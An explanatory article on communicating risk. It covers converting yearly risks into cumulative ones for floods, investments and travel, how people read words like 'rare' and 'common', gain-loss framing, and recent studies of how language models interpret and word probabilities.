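A homeowner's small chance of a flood each year, or a commuter's small chance of a crash on each trip, can become large over many years or trips. The same figure can be high or low depending on the period it covers. For example, a 7% risk of breast cancer is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime, according to *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*.

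An assistant often has a risk figure for one period when the user needs it for another. For instance, a flood map gives a yearly chance, but someone taking out a 30-year mortgage wants to know the chance of a flood over all 30 years. The chance that an event happens at least once in a period is called its cumulative probability.

### Converting a yearly risk

The easiest way to calculate a cumulative probability is to start with the chance that nothing happens. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 99% chance of staying dry. The chance that it stays dry for two years is 0.99 × 0.99, and for 30 years it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. That leaves a 26% chance of at least one flood. If p is the chance in each period and n is the number of periods:

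P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk | Chance each time | Number of times | Chance × number | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100-year flood" during a 30-year mortgage | 1% | 30 | 30% | 26% |
| Market fall with a 5% yearly chance, over 20 years | 5% | 20 | 100% | 64% |
| One-in-a-million accident, over 10,000 journeys | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 1% | About 1% |

Simple multiplication gives the average number of events, not the chance of at least one. Among 100 such houses, there would be about 30 floods in 30 years, but only 26 houses would flood, because about 4 of them would flood more than once. For the 10,000 journeys, the two methods give about the same answer because two accidents in a lifetime of commuting are so unlikely. Multiplication works well as long as the total stays below about 10%.

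### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the chance is the same in every period and that the periods are independent, so a flood this year doesn't change the chance of one next year. The American Society of Civil Engineers (2026) notes that engineering tools for extreme rain and floods typically make both assumptions. But if a warmer climate or new building upstream raised the yearly chance steadily from 1% to 2% during the mortgage, the 30-year risk would be about 36% instead of 26%.

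Years are not independent when bad ones cluster, as they may during a wet spell or a financial crisis. If the long-run average stays the same, clustering means that fewer 30-year periods have any flood and more have several. The formula, which assumes independence, then overstates the chance of at least one flood and understates the chance of several.

An average can also combine people whose risks are very different. In an invented town, half the houses have a 0.2% yearly chance of flooding and the other half have a 1.8% chance. The average is 1% a year, which works out to about 26% over 30 years. That figure would be wrong for every owner, because the 30-year chance is about 6% for the first group and 42% for the second.

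Medical risks often change over time, because some side effects appear in the first weeks and others only after years. The primer *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* points out that trials usually follow patients for a few years at most. An assistant that calculates a 20-year risk from a two-year trial is assuming that the rate stays constant, and should tell the user so.

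### How well people add up risks

In *Older people's understanding of cumulative risks*, Fuller, Dudley and Blacktop (2004) asked 81 patients aged 66 to 97 to imagine that they had recently had a stroke and had an irregular heartbeat that could cause another. Their yearly risk of stroke would be 4% on one treatment and 12% on the other. The patients saw these risks on a picture of 100 people, then marked how many they thought would have had a stroke after five and ten years.

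Most patients multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years. At 4% a year for five years, this gives 20%, which is close to the correct 18.5%. At 12% a year for ten years, it gives 120%, and many patients marked all 100 people when the correct number was 72. Other answers were much less accurate. Estimates for the 4% risk over five years ranged from 2% to 100%, and ten patients thought fewer than 20 people in 100 would have a stroke in ten years at 12% a year. Up to 13 patients could not answer a given question.

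The "correct" 72% is too high for many of these patients. It applies only to people who live long enough to face the risk for ten years, and half of the participants were 81 or older.

The time period also affects how two treatments compare. After one year, the better treatment in this scenario lowers the risk of stroke from 12% to 4%, a difference of 8 percentage points. After ten years, the difference is about 39 points, but the relative reduction has shrunk from 67% to 54% because the risk with the worse treatment cannot rise above 100%. Fuller and colleagues recommend showing patients the risks at one, five and ten years, though they did not test whether this helps.

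*Narrative visualizations* (Fansher, Walls and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research found people underestimate cumulative risks on average. It adds that this average may combine one group that severely underestimates the risk with another that slightly overestimates it. If so, a single correction, such as "the risk is higher than you think", would mislead the second group.

Researchers can make the same mistake as patients. Fansher and colleagues told participants that if 4% of a community had COVID-19, there was a 40% chance that at least one person at a dinner for ten was infected. That is 10 × 4%, but the formula gives 33.5%. The true chance would probably be even lower, because guests from the same household often infect each other, so their risks are not independent.

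### Better understanding or more alarm

A danger seems greater when its risk is given for a longer period. In two studies of flood risk, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people given information for a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people given it for one year. The Making Numbers Meaningful review has one finding that lifetime figures feel larger, and it grades that evidence as weak. A stronger reaction is reasonable because a 30-year risk is larger than a one-year risk, but it doesn't show that readers know how large the risk is.

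Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, asked residents of a flood-prone community about four descriptions of the same risk: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. How well residents understood a description did not match how persuasive they found it, and the 26% version had potential problems. Residents preferred concrete reference points. Experiments on flood insurance, however, suggest that stating the cumulative risk over many years can make people's estimates more accurate and improve their decisions about cover.

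The experiment by Fansher and colleagues shows that people can raise their estimate of a risk without becoming more concerned about it. The researchers recruited 1,592 Americans the day before Thanksgiving in 2020 and analysed the 532 who planned to eat with people from outside their household. Among those who saw only a bar graph with the 40% figure, estimates of the risk rose, but average concern fell by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. Others saw pictures that built up the 40% step by step, and their concern did not change significantly. The researchers found no difference between the groups in whether people changed their plans.

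When the researchers repeated the experiment in 2022 with an imaginary disease, concern did not fall, so the original fall may have been due to chance or specific to the pandemic. People who saw the step-by-step version rated their own understanding about 12 points higher than those who saw only the final picture. But the question asked whether they understood why the risk was about 40%, and that figure was wrong. The clear explanation had made people more confident in a wrong number, and an assistant could do the same by explaining a faulty calculation well.

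An assistant can reduce the danger of alarming or falsely reassuring people by giving both the yearly and the long-term figure, such as "about 1% a year, which adds up to about 26% over 30 years". If it gives only one, it should choose the period that fits the user's decision. The 30-year figure is necessary for someone with a 30-year mortgage but not for someone renting for a year. People's preferences offer little help with this choice. In the focus groups described in *Absolute risk representation in cardiovascular disease prevention*, patients and family doctors mostly preferred a five-year heart risk to a ten-year one, but the five-year figures were the ones the researchers had shown them.

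### Floods that seem to be "due"

A "100-year flood" is a flood so high that it has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any given year. The 100 years is its return period, the average time between such floods. Many people mistake this for a schedule, according to ASCE, and the hydrologist Richard Vogel warns in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that return periods give many people a false sense of security. Two 100-year floods can come in successive years, and the chance of at least one in 100 years is 63% if the years are independent.

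The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes how Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested people's understanding of return periods. They showed 243 students a picture of a creek with flood levels marked in one of three ways: as return periods, as yearly percentages, or only as A, B and C. Half of each group read that the creek had reached the 10-year level last year, and the other half read that it had last reached it ten years ago. The students then judged how likely another flood was.

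Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if the last one was ten years ago, as if the next were due. Those who saw only letters made the opposite error, thinking a flood was more likely if one had just happened. Students who saw percentages were the least affected by the date of the last flood. A second survey of 803 people produced the same pattern. The percentage group still overestimated the risk, but by less than the other groups, and the clearer format did not significantly reduce their concern.

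These results support translating "100-year flood" into "a 1% chance each year", even if the user uses the older term. GFDRR's *A 100-year flood does not only happen once every 100 years* introduces an online tool that does this conversion. A home buyer also needs to know that the 1% applies at the edge of the flood plain, and that houses on lower ground inside it face a higher risk. A house in a 100-year flood plain therefore has at least a 26% chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage, according to Texas State University's *What's a 100-year flood?*.

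Weather forecasts confuse people in a different way, because people may not know what the percentage refers to. In a survey published in 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Forecasters mean that it rains on about 3 in 10 days with such a forecast. New York was the only city where most people chose that meaning. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the day, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area.

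One weather system can bring rain for several hours in a row, so the chances of rain in each hour are not independent. Treating them as independent would wrongly turn a 30% chance in each of the next eight hours into a 94% chance for the whole day. An assistant should look up the forecast for the whole day instead.

### What a saver needs to know

A saver needs to know how likely a loss is, how large it could be, and how both depend on when they will need the money. They can't learn any of this from the table's 64% chance of a market fall, because prices can recover.

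A hypothetical fund gains 8% in 95 years out of 100 and loses 30% in the other five. Over 20 years there is a 64% chance of at least one bad year, but a saver with exactly one would still end up with about three times the original sum. The chance of finishing with less than they put in, before fees and inflation, is only about 1.6%, because that would take at least four bad years.

So the chance of a loss falls from 5% over one year to 1.6% over 20 years, but the possible loss grows. A saver can lose at most 30% in a single year, while over 20 years about 3 savers in 1,000 would have five or more bad years and lose at least 47% of their money. "Shares are safer in the long run" is therefore true of this fund only if "safer" means that a loss is less likely. If bad years cluster, heavy losses are more likely than calculated here.

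Investment firms often describe risk by volatility, which measures how far returns typically spread around their average. The invented fund has an average yearly return of 6.1% and a volatility of about 8.3%. A second fund that gains 4.2% in 95% of years and 42.2% in the other 5% has the same average and volatility, but it never loses money. Unexpectedly good years raise volatility just as bad ones do, and volatility does not measure the chance of a loss.

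A risk score gives the saver even less detail. EU rules require sellers of many investment products to provide a Key Information Document, which rates the product's risk on a scale from 1 to 7. A saver who sees a "4" can tell that the product is riskier than a "3", but not how often or how much people lose. The document therefore also shows what an example investment might be worth under unfavourable, moderate and other scenarios, including at the end of a recommended holding period. These scenarios give the size of a possible loss and a time period, but not how likely each scenario is, which an assistant would need to find elsewhere.

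The period over which returns are shown can strongly affect what people choose. The economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that people put more of their retirement savings into shares when they saw the range of returns over 30 years than when they saw it for single years. The people who saw 30-year returns didn't necessarily understand the risk better, because those returns don't show the bad years in which a nervous saver might sell. Yearly returns, though, make losses look frequent to someone who won't touch the money for decades. Someone saving for retirement could use both, but someone who needs the money for a house in two years mainly needs the two-year risk.

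### Choosing the right unit for journeys

The risk from travel depends on how often a person travels and for how many years. Someone who makes two journeys on each of 250 working days a year makes 10,000 journeys in 20 years. If each journey carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, the total risk over those 20 years is about 1%. Presenting only the risk per journey could make a precaution such as a seat belt seem pointless, even though the traveller will repeat the choice thousands of times.

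Measuring risk per journey or per mile can change which way of travelling looks safer. Suppose one way kills 1 in a million passengers per journey, and the average journey is 1,000 miles. Another kills 1 in 10 million per journey, but its average journey is only 10 miles. The first is ten times as dangerous per journey but a tenth as dangerous per mile. Someone choosing how to make a particular trip should usually compare the two over the same distance. Someone deciding whether to take an extra trip needs to know the risk of that trip.

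As with the houses in the invented town, the average risk per mile or per journey may not apply to a particular traveller, because it covers both sober drivers in daylight and drunk drivers at night.

### How AI models handle money and hazards

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports that 19% of retail investors across 13 countries, and 30% of those in the United States, use AI tools to select or change investments. The study tested seven models in 3,360 advisory conversations about legitimate, high-risk and fraudulent investments, and compared them with 1,201 people. The models were better than people at detecting fraud and at resisting investors who had already made up their minds. Fraud warnings are useful, but most savers also need to know the risks of legitimate investments.

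*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. It found financial misconceptions, errors carried over from one step to the next, and outdated or invented information. Forecasts became more accurate when the researchers grounded them in companies' official filings. Carried-over errors are a particular danger for long-term risks, because a small mistake in a yearly rate grows when the model applies it over 20 or 30 years.

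Models' answers also reflect different levels of risk tolerance. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three models answer a standard questionnaire for investors. Gemini's answers were moderate and highly consistent, Llama's were more conservative, and GPT's were moderately aggressive and varied the most. All three generally answered as long-term investors, and their answers changed when the researchers assigned them an age, a level of wealth and investment experience. If the same defaults affect their advice, a user who leaves out these details could get advice suited to someone with decades to recover from a loss.

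*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tested how nine models chose phrases to describe probabilities in six settings, including flood prediction. The setting alone could change how well a model's wording matched the numbers. Giving the models summary figures instead of raw samples made them less sensitive to the setting. Seven of the nine models were small or medium-sized open ones, so the results may not apply to the assistants most people use.

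These studies measured fraud warnings, stock picks, attitudes to risk and choice of words, but not how well an assistant explains the way a risk builds up. Developers can avoid arithmetic errors by having the assistant run the formula as code. The assistant still has to ask how long the user will own the house or keep the investment, and explain that the result assumes the yearly chance stays the same.

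## Words such as "rare" and "likely"

An assistant can also describe a risk without a number, by calling a side effect "rare" or a loss "unlikely". Researchers call such words verbal probability terms. Doctors rely on them heavily. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* cites one survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers when discussing screening tests. The words are short and easy to read, but the reader has to guess which probability the writer meant.

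### What "common" means officially and to readers

In 1998, the European Commission tried to fix the meaning of five such words in medicine leaflets by giving each a numerical range. The table compares that scale, as reproduced in *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), with lay people's estimates, which *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pooled from earlier studies.

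| Word | Official meaning | Average lay estimate | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 5% to 100% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 58.7% | 10% to 100% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 17.6% | 0% to 90% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10.0% | 0% to 80% |
| Very rare | Under 0.01% | Not pooled | Not pooled |

When laypeople estimate how often a "rare" side effect occurs, their average answer is at least 100 times the official figure. They also read "common" and "very common" as almost the same, although the official range for "very common" begins where the range for "common" ends. Telling them whether the side effect is mild or severe changes their estimates only modestly.

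These averages may exaggerate how badly a typical reader misjudges a tiny risk, because large errors can only be overestimates. If 90 people answer 0.1% and 10 people answer 50%, the average is about 5%. The options offered also affect the results. In one of the studies, women attending follow-up visits for breast cancer could choose only from options between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% chose 1 in 10,000, which fits the European scale, but 51% chose the same answer for "very rare".

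Misreading is still widespread when researchers count the people who misread the words instead of averaging everyone's estimates. Across two studies with 1,053 participants, about 70% misinterpreted the official words, though 1,003 of the participants came from a single survey of English adults. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of the adults in that survey thought a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 in 10 people.

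Experts in different fields attach different numbers to the same everyday words. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a directive under which US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" to mean 5% to 20%. A 7% chance is therefore "very unlikely" in an intelligence report and "common" in a European medicine leaflet. Both labels can make sense, because a side effect that affects 7% of users is common to a regulator thinking about a million patients, yet any one of those patients will probably not get it.

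### How words change decisions

Büchter and colleagues pooled ten randomised trials in which people read short leaflets about a medicine. The leaflets differed only in whether they gave the frequency of side effects in words or in numbers. Words raised readers' average estimate of the risk by about 35 percentage points for "common" side effects and by about 10 points for "rare" ones.

In one trial of 120 heart patients, those who read that a side effect was "rare" put the chance at 18.0% on average, while those who read the equivalent number put it at 2.1%, according to Yang and colleagues. Even 2.1% is far too high, since "rare" means less than 0.1%. In the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of the people who saw a number gave the correct probability.

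People who saw numbers were also more satisfied with the leaflet and more willing to take the medicine. On a six-point scale, their willingness was 1.45 points higher when the side effects were very common, 0.90 points higher when they were common and 0.39 points higher when they were rare. However, most participants were only imagining that they had the illness, and they answered right after reading the leaflet.

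The Making Numbers Meaningful review also concludes that words affect what people intend to do more than numbers alone. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence as strong, with eight of ten findings showing the effect. When the words describe side effects, people become less willing to take the drug. Both reviews draw on many of the same British experiments with the European scale, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Words that better match the numbers they stand for might have a smaller effect.

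Words do not always make a risk seem larger. Among six findings that used other terms, words and numbers had the same effect in two, and words made a risk seem smaller in one. In another, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. In the pooled lay estimates, people read "likely" as about 72% and "very likely" as about 84%, which may explain why high probabilities seem lower in words. A treatment that works 95% of the time sounds less reliable when an assistant calls it "very likely" to work.

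### How four chatbots read the words

Chatbots learn from text written by people, so they might pick up the lay meanings of these words. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested this in March 2025 by asking four chatbots to interpret ten terms. They worded the questions as a patient might, and varied the severity of the illness and whether the patient sounded anxious. In one experiment the chatbots could answer freely, and in another they were told to give a single probability.

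| Model | Free answers without a number | "Rare" | "Uncommon" | "Common" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 4.9% | 10.6% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 65.5% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 16.5% |

Three of the four usually gave no number when they could answer freely. Anxious wording made the odds of an answer without a number 4.6 times as high, and a severe illness more than tripled them. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer and scored slightly better on a standard readability formula, which rewards short words and short sentences.

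Leaving out an exact number is sometimes reasonable. If a doctor has told a patient that a complication is "rare", the assistant cannot know what the doctor meant, and any single figure would be a guess. A more helpful reply would give the official range for "rare", explain that not everyone uses it, and suggest asking the doctor for the number.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots' numbers were closer to lay readings than to the European scale. This is true of the chatbots' average for "common", 36.2%, but less clear for individual models. Claude, which barely distinguished "common" from "uncommon", gave 16.5% for "common", much nearer to the official ceiling of 10% than to the lay average of 59%. For "rare", the chatbots' average of 4.2% is less than half the lay estimate but more than 40 times the official maximum. The results show more firmly that none of the four chatbots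 followed the European scale for these words, and that they disagreed with each other.

Anxious wording from the user or a more severe illness also significantly changed the numbers for 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word. A worried patient and a calm one could therefore get different numbers for the same word in the same leaflet.

Suppose a user pastes in a European leaflet that lists headaches as "common" and liver inflammation as "rare", and asks how many people get them. An assistant using the chatbots' average readings would answer that, in every 1,000 people, about 362 get headaches and about 42 get liver inflammation. In the leaflet, "common" means between 10 and 100 people in every 1,000, and "rare" means no more than 1.

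The companies have since replaced all four models, so the rates in the table may not describe today's assistants. The test is still useful to repeat, because an assistant could pass much of it if its developer just gave it the European scale.

### Nineteen models and eleven words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) is a larger study that included several newer models. It asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven terms, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared their answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. Each model answered ten times for each term, in two formats, one allowing only a number and the other adding a short explanation.

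Overall, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and they agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other words higher numbers than people did. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50%.

The averages for the opposites "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models, so the models placed the two words about 5 points higher on average than people did.

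Models in the study rated both positive words and negative words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", higher than people did. The study's summary emphasises a bias for negative words, but the evidence that they differ from positive words is weaker. The extra shift for negative words averaged 2.1 points across the 19 models, at the edge of statistical significance, and was not significant when the models had to explain their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive.

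If a model uses a word in the same way when it writes, readers will infer a lower probability than the model meant. "Side effects are unlikely" would be a little too reassuring, and "recovery is unlikely" a little too gloomy. To test whether models read and write these words consistently, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is worse than answering 50 every time.

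Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent but did not bring them closer to people's. It also caused some odd errors. In several runs, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing instead of interpreting "almost certain", and in one case it answered 1%.

This upward shift does not match the results from March 2025. On average, the four chatbots in that test took "rare", "common" and "possible" to mean lower probabilities than patients do, although Gemini 2.0 took "common" and "possible" to mean higher ones. The two studies used different models, human averages and prompts, and only one of them asked about illness. It is too early to adjust every assistant's wording in the same direction. A developer would do better to test the specific model on the kinds of questions its users ask.

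Context may matter even more in real conversations. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier work by Belem and colleagues found that models gave the same word a higher number when it came with a statement the model rated as true. An assistant interpreting a doctor's "unlikely" could therefore mix its own estimate of the risk into its account of what the doctor said.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

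An assistant with a risk calculator has the opposite task, which is to turn a number into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this in July 2026 with invented predictions. Each prediction was a list of 100 estimates of a probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. Nine models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how uncertain the prediction was.

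The researchers scored two things:

- Consistency is the share of pairs of repeated answers that were identical. A model that always gives the same phrase for the same input scores 1.
- Calibration measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers. For every two cases that received different phrases, a model earns 1 point if the case with the stronger phrase has the higher number, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise. The total is divided by the number of such pairs, and the score then falls if the model left some of the phrases unused.

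GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration on likelihood. The next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78 for calibration. The calibration score measures only whether the phrases are in the right order, so a model could score well while rating every risk one step too high. A separate comparison suggests that GPT-5.4 did not do this, as its phrases differed from experts' definitions by only about 8 percentage points on average. Nobody has checked whether ordinary readers would understand its phrases the same way.

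The lowest probability in the test was 5%, so even GPT-5.4's high score doesn't show how the model would describe a side effect that affects 1 in 2,000 people.

On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data. This result is harder to interpret than the one for likelihood. Choosing phrases at random would score about 0.5 before the deduction for unused phrases, so a score of 0.37 must partly reflect that deduction, unless the model tended to use the phrases backwards. The deduction may also be unfair here, because the estimates in each list typically varied by no more than about 7 percentage points around their average. A model that never called such a prediction "completely uncertain" may have been right.

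The measure of uncertainty also affects the score. The main analysis used a figure that works like a sample size, with larger values meaning more certain predictions. But the spread of the estimates also depends on the probability. A prediction centred on 5% with a sample size of 50 typically varies by about 3.5 percentage points, while one centred on 45% with a sample size of 150 varies by about 4.0. The main analysis treats the first as more uncertain, even though its estimates lie closer together. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the models by variance, which measures the spread, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 and three other models passed 0.40. The models were better at describing uncertainty than the main score suggests, but still much worse at this than at describing likelihood.

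The researchers then tested whether the long lists of estimates were the problem by giving the models the most likely value and the sample size directly, so that no calculation was necessary. Calibration did not improve for any model, and GPT-5.4's performance stayed the same. They conclude that the difficulty lies in turning numbers into words. For uncertainty, another possible explanation is that a sample size alone is hard to translate into a phrase such as "somewhat certain". The experiment did not test a plain range such as "8% to 12%".

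Developers could use a fixed table that assigns a phrase to each range of probabilities. This would be more dependable than letting the model choose the phrase, although readers could still misunderstand it.

### What words do well

Words can convey the gist of a risk, which may be all that someone needs. In the English survey, 45% of people thought a "common" side effect was likely or very likely to happen to them, compared with 5.8% for a "rare" one. Almost everyone therefore understood that a rare side effect would probably not affect them. But the words did not convey finer distinctions. People reacted to "uncommon" (8.1%), "rare" (5.8%) and "very rare" (4.1%) in much the same way, although each official range is about ten times lower than the one before.

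Words may also help when an answer covers many risks. In one study of information about several methods of birth control, people found verbal labels alone easier to understand than percentages, whether or not the percentages came with labels. Büchter and colleagues also think words can be useful when readers struggle with numbers or a page has too many of them.

Words for probability can also imply advice. "There is a chance it will work" encourages a patient to try a treatment, while "it is unlikely to work" discourages it, and both could describe a 20% chance. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, argue that this implied advice lets speakers influence their listeners and save face. That can be useful between friends, but it is a drawback in an assistant that is supposed to give information, because the user may not notice the advice and cannot check the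 number behind it.

Numbers can look better founded than they are. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) points out that people attach precise probabilities to personal judgements, which tend to be overconfident, as well as to statistics. An assistant without data should not turn "possibly" into "30%" just to satisfy a preference for numbers.

Where data exist, most people want the number. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* covered 12 groups, and in 10 of them a majority preferred numbers, alone or together with words. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this preference as moderate. The strongest argument against using words alone is that there may be no suitable word for very small risks. In one study of general practice patients, the two terms with the lowest estimates were "rarely", at 7.5%, and "almost never", at 9.9%,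 both far above a risk of 1 in 2,000 (0.05%).

### A word with its number

Giving a number with the word, as in "unlikely (20%)", works better than the word alone. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that numbers, with or without words, brought people's interpretations closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell low probabilities from high ones. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* (2020) reports that people's estimates were higher and less accurate with words alone than with words and numbers together, especially for low risks.

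The benefit of adding a word to the number is much less certain. It may help people use the figure. In one study described by Ancker and colleagues, participants were better at answering questions about a probability or recalling it when a word accompanied it. But the word can also shift people's estimates towards its everyday meaning. Yang and colleagues report a trial with 339 people in which adding the European words to numerical ranges raised estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, four of them significantly. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* (2020) found two studies that compared words plus numbers with numbers alone. One had mixed results, and the other found no difference in what people expected.

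Whether the word or the number comes first may affect how people understand a risk. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" came first, people more often pictured an outcome at the extreme end of the possible range, or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly evenly above and below the correct one. The researchers suggest that people give most weight to whatever they read first.

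An assistant that answers questions about a European leaflet could therefore give the number first and then explain the word: "Between 1 and 10 in every 100 people get headaches. The leaflet calls this 'common'." The number conveys the probability, and the explanation helps the patient read the rest of the leaflet. This wording is a reasonable choice given the evidence on order, though no experiment has tested it in a chatbot's answer.

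If the source gives only a word, the assistant needs to find out whether that word has an official range. For a leaflet that uses the European scale, the assistant can supply the range. It should first check that the leaflet uses the scale, because in an audit of 100 leaflets, only 66% of frequently dispensed products followed the recommended format. The scale also includes "not known", for side effects whose frequency can't be estimated from the available data. In that case, the assistant should say so and not offer a figure. A word in a doctor's letter or a news story has no official range, so the assistant should say that the writer didn't give a number, then give a figure from a better source if there is one.

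## Gains, losses and the wording of the question

Even with an exact number, an assistant can usually state a risk as the chance of a good outcome or of a bad one. If 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, it can say that 90 survive or that 10 die. Presenting the same probability in either way is called gain-loss framing. Users also frame their questions, for example by writing that a treatment has "a 60% chance of working" or "a 40% chance of failing". Framing can therefore affect both the person who reads the answer and the model that reads the question.

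### How frames and anecdotes affect people

The Making Numbers Meaningful review found strong evidence that framing changes what people intend to do. People are more willing to choose a treatment when they read that 90% of patients survive than when they read that 10% die. They are less willing to take it when they read that 10% of people get side effects than when they read that 90% do not.

The grades rest on only a few findings. Two of the three findings on benefits showed the effect. In the third, framing a vaccine's success rate differently changed how likely success seemed but not whether people intended to have the vaccine. The findings on side effects were all consistent with each other. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence on actual behaviour as insufficient because they had only one finding.

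Framing can have a large effect on people's choices. In a well-known study of a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer, 18% of people chose radiation when they saw survival rates and 47% when they saw death rates. Surgery is more dangerous at first but gives a better chance of surviving five years, and death rates may draw attention to the early danger.

Anecdotes can have a similar effect. A 5% chance of a headache may seem larger if the answer also describes Tom and Jane, who got headaches from the drug. The review grades this evidence as moderate for both perceptions and intentions, but only two of the four findings on intentions showed an effect, and both came from the same paper. The direction of the effect depends on whether the story ends well or badly. To represent a 5% risk fairly, an assistant would need 19 stories about people who didn't get headaches for every story about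 someone who did, so it is simpler to leave the stories out.

### Why equivalent statements may not seem equivalent

Tversky and Kahneman's classic explanation is that people avoid risks when they think about gains but accept them to avoid losses. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Most people chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, most people chose the gamble.

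The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people may also read the numbers as minimums. In one of his experiments, 64% of participants said they took figures such as "400 die" to mean "at least 400", and 30% took them as exact. When he added "exactly", 73% of participants chose consistently across the two frames. Yeo notes in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures* that other researchers failed to replicate Mandel's finding that framing effects depend on this reading, so the reading is at most part of the explanation.

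For anyone who reads the numbers this way, the two statements about the operation give different information. "At least 90 survive" means no more than 10 die, while "at least 10 die" allows for any number of deaths from 10 to 100.

### When the user's wording changes the advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether models give different advice when a user words the same probability differently. They wrote 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education or careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. They gave each scenario four possible chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and worded each chance as a gain, as a loss and neutrally, which made 2,880 prompts. They asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and to rate the risk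 from 1 to 5.

Switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete groups. Only 42 groups, or 0.6%, switched between "yes" and "no". The other changes were all to or from "uncertain". In 1,301 groups the answer was "uncertain" with gain wording and "no" with loss wording, and in 681 it was "yes" with gain wording and "uncertain" with loss wording. Together these make up 92% of the changes, so loss wording usually made the advice more negative.

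GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive, changing its recommendation in 63.3% of groups. The other six ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.4% for GPT-5, and averaged about 27%. Random variation explains only a small part of these changes. When the researchers ran three of the models repeatedly on more conversational versions of the prompts, answers differed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% when it was opposite.

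The wording also affected the explanations. Three people with computer science backgrounds rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, without knowing which model or wording had produced them. Answers to loss wording made the action seem riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and told the user more directly what to do (3.55 against 3.23), but did not sound clearly more certain. The differences are small, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately.

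The test measures consistency, and most of the scenarios have no correct answer. The prompts include little about how much the user could gain or lose, so "uncertain" is often a sensible reply. A human adviser might take "a 40% chance of failing" as a sign that the user is worried. But the user may have copied the figure from a leaflet, and if so, the advice should not depend on the leaflet's wording.

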